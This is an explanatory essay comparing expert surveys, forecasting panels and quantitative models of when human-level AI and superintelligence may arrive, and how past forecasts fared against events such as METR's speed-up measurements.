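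The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion. Experts may take years to agree about a system that is already running, so AGI itself could arrive before the date in the table. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report that used questions of this kind after a reader noticed that it had presented predictions of what the panel would say as ordinary probabilities.

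### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how long superintelligence would take after that. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of reaching the first stage by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of following within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The most-cited researchers gave lower chances of 5 and 50 per cent.

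These answers show how much the extra step from human-level AI to superintelligence can matter. If there is an even chance of human-level AI by 2042, the AI Impacts date, and a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years, the chance of superintelligence by 2072 is at least 37.5 per cent. It would be higher than that, because human-level AI might arrive after 2042 and superintelligence follow quickly. For 2044, the minimum is 5 per cent.

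The respondents knew nothing of today's language models, so their answers are mainly of historical interest. But researchers still treat superintelligence as a separate, harder problem. In the Cybernews poll, just over half said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6 per cent said the same of superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* The poll also shows how loosely people use these words, since 5.9 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence already existed.

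People who expect the step to be short think automated researchers will make it happen. The AI Futures Project models the time between an "automated coder", which a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers, and an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026 the group changed its model so that better software has its full effect only after a new training run, which made the fastest transitions less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, also suspected that AI research involves delays that simple models leave out, so he set a minimum of six months for the transition in a quarter of his simulations. Whether the step takes months or decades depends mostly on whether AI progress speeds itself up, and the older surveys recorded only opinions on that.

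### A difference of 56 years

The AI Impacts survey also shows how far wording can move a date. Researchers put "full automation of labor" 56 years later than "high-level machine intelligence", although by the survey's definitions it should come no later. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor comes when people could build machines to do the same for any occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

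The gap also appeared in other rounds of the survey. It was 69 years in 2023 and more than a century in 2022. AI Impacts notes that the two questions always get very different answers, but its researchers do not know why. One possible reason is that "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgery or teaching, and of what might go wrong in them. Some respondents may also have been thinking about whether customers and lawmakers would accept machines, although both questions ask only what is feasible. Nobody can say which answer is closer to what respondents believe, so the 2042 date is misleading on its own.

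Turning the answers into a single date requires further choices. Some respondents name the year by which AI will have a given chance of reaching a milestone, and others give the chance that it will do so by a given year. Statisticians then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps involve judgement. For example, if one expert is sure AI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure it will arrive in 2100, the average of their probabilities is 50 per cent in every year between, so the median could be any of those years.

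The forecast date also depends on who answers the survey. Researchers replied to only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 invitations, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. A survey with more company staff would probably have produced an earlier date, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

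### Opinions, trends and models

Expert opinion has the great advantage that it can take into account things nobody has measured, but it usually changes too slowly. The AI Impacts median for "every task" was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. People who use their evidence well should revise their forecasts later about as often as earlier, but this median has moved earlier all three times. That could be chance, since there were so few revisions. However, the largest revision came within 14 months, the period in which ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that many researchers had not expected AI to do what it then did.

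Trend extrapolation responds faster, but it assumes that the benchmarks will keep pace with the capabilities that matter. In May 2026 Todd used the trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of around six hours at an 80 per cent success rate, but METR measured three hours and six minutes. If the horizon doubles about every four months, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by only about four months.

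The gap between tests and real work is larger. The 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI is about five doublings, or 20 months at the same rate. A constant gap of that size would make forecasts from benchmarks wrong by less than two years. But the gap has been widening, so the delay grows over time, and nobody can yet say by how much.

Models of the research process try to represent the causes of progress. The AI Futures Project published a simple one in August. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The model assumes that $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months until it reaches the level of an automated coder. The waiting time in months is then

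$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{\text{coder}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. Together these give a forecast of about 21 months, or May 2028. The present speed-up is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees put it at 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An earlier METR study found at most 1.2, which would push the date back to May 2029, though METR itself considered that figure too low. Disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore shifts the forecast by 20 months.

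The group can base its full model's forecast on coding speed-up, time horizons or company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but it should reassure outsiders less, because the same few people guessed the important inputs each time and admit that they may have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views.

Readers also tend to quote a model's output as if it were its builders' opinion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that an older Epoch AI model gave a median arrival date of 2036 for "transformative AI", AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. The model's inputs were extrapolated trends, and its result did not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff.

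Models also leave out whatever their builders failed to think of, and it is hard to know whether correcting for that should move the date earlier or later. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, once moved his own date for a superhuman programmer to 2030 because he distrusted the group's model, which gave December 2028. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked like the better forecast, but by November he was forecasting a more demanding milestone for 2027.

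### Experts who were too slow

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts an 8.6 per cent chance, of the gold-medal result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In spring 2026 the institute's expert panel expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos nearly reached that length before the survey closed. By the same measurement, the experts expected progress to be too slow, while Todd extrapolated too fast a rate.

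The institute had also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, the Clay Institute's list that includes Navier–Stokes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. This apparently happened within about a year. That outcome is consistent with a 60 per cent forecast, but few people who gave that answer can have expected it so soon. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at about 81 per cent and another quarter at only 30 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

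Specialists in AI forecasting have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who adjusted his expectations after two new models far exceeded them, only for the next models to exceed them again. Zvi, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR later estimated a factor of about two at Anthropic from all causes combined.

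One forecast about acceleration itself has not yet been resolved. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, a threefold speed-up across the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the median answers as 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. METR has found a speed-up of about twofold at a single company.

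It would be hasty to use this evidence to move every expert date earlier by a fixed number of years, because the forecasting questions with known answers are mostly about tests, where AI does best. It is much harder to check whether experts also underestimate how soon AI will do a whole job.

### Forecasters who ran ahead

Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a version of Anthropic's prediction about a 6 per cent chance.

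*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it made many dated claims. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI had advanced at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Its account of early 2026, when programming was to be largely automated, fitted events well. So did the lead it gave American models over Chinese ones, which was about six months in the scenario and seven in reality. Its account of mid-2026 fitted badly, because China had not merged its AI projects into one and American companies had not made their systems as secure as the scenario supposed. The biggest error was about public interest in AI, which had not risen in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it.

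The authors graded these predictions themselves, and they left out some older ones whose dates had passed. Even so, a scenario that most readers took for science fiction in 2025 was closer to events than many median expert forecasts, at least on what AI companies' systems could do.

The assessment changed sharply in November, when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That put reality five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in August the speed-up from AI had been one of the measures furthest behind. Some of the change came from better information, because the August figures were partly guesses about work inside the companies, and METR had since seen some of that work. METR's own range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3, and at the low end the lead would probably disappear.

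Much older predictions were wrong by decades. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Such failures led people to suspect that forecasters always place human-level AI the same distance away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked.

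The surveys no longer fit that pattern well. The median forecast in the AI Impacts survey was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Müller and Bostrom's respondents named the 2040s more than a decade ago, and most surveys still give dates near there, so the expected wait has shortened. Today's forecasters also have measurements of progress, which Simon lacked. They may still be wrong, but the measurements can help them find out sooner.

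### After METR's report

METR's report moved several forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The most striking change came from Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and had long thought slow improvement more likely than a runaway process. Speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine calls such an early date an outlier and says that even people who fear such risks mostly expect them in a few years.

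Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months.

Several people changed their minds because of one report about one company, and most could not see its strongest evidence. Their agreement therefore supports the new dates much less than it would if they had worked from separate evidence. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the conclusion.

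### Decades or years

Surveys, Metaculus and the models all support the claim that human-level AI will probably come within decades, and even the slow-moving expert panel implies about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 on a demanding definition. The main exception is the question about occupations. Superintelligence within decades has less support, because few surveys cover it. If Müller and Bostrom's 75 per cent still holds, the panel's figure implies at least a 30 per cent chance by 2080. That is high enough to take the possibility seriously, but far too low to predict that it will happen.

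The claim that superintelligence will arrive within years has much less support. It relies on a few related models, evidence that outsiders cannot check, and the assumption that nobody deliberately slows down. It can also be tested soonest. If AI companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2027, the November forecast will have failed, although a delay of a year or two would be little evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2050. If they no longer need them, most of the survey dates for human-level AI will look far too late, and people will be able to measure how long the step to superintelligence takes.
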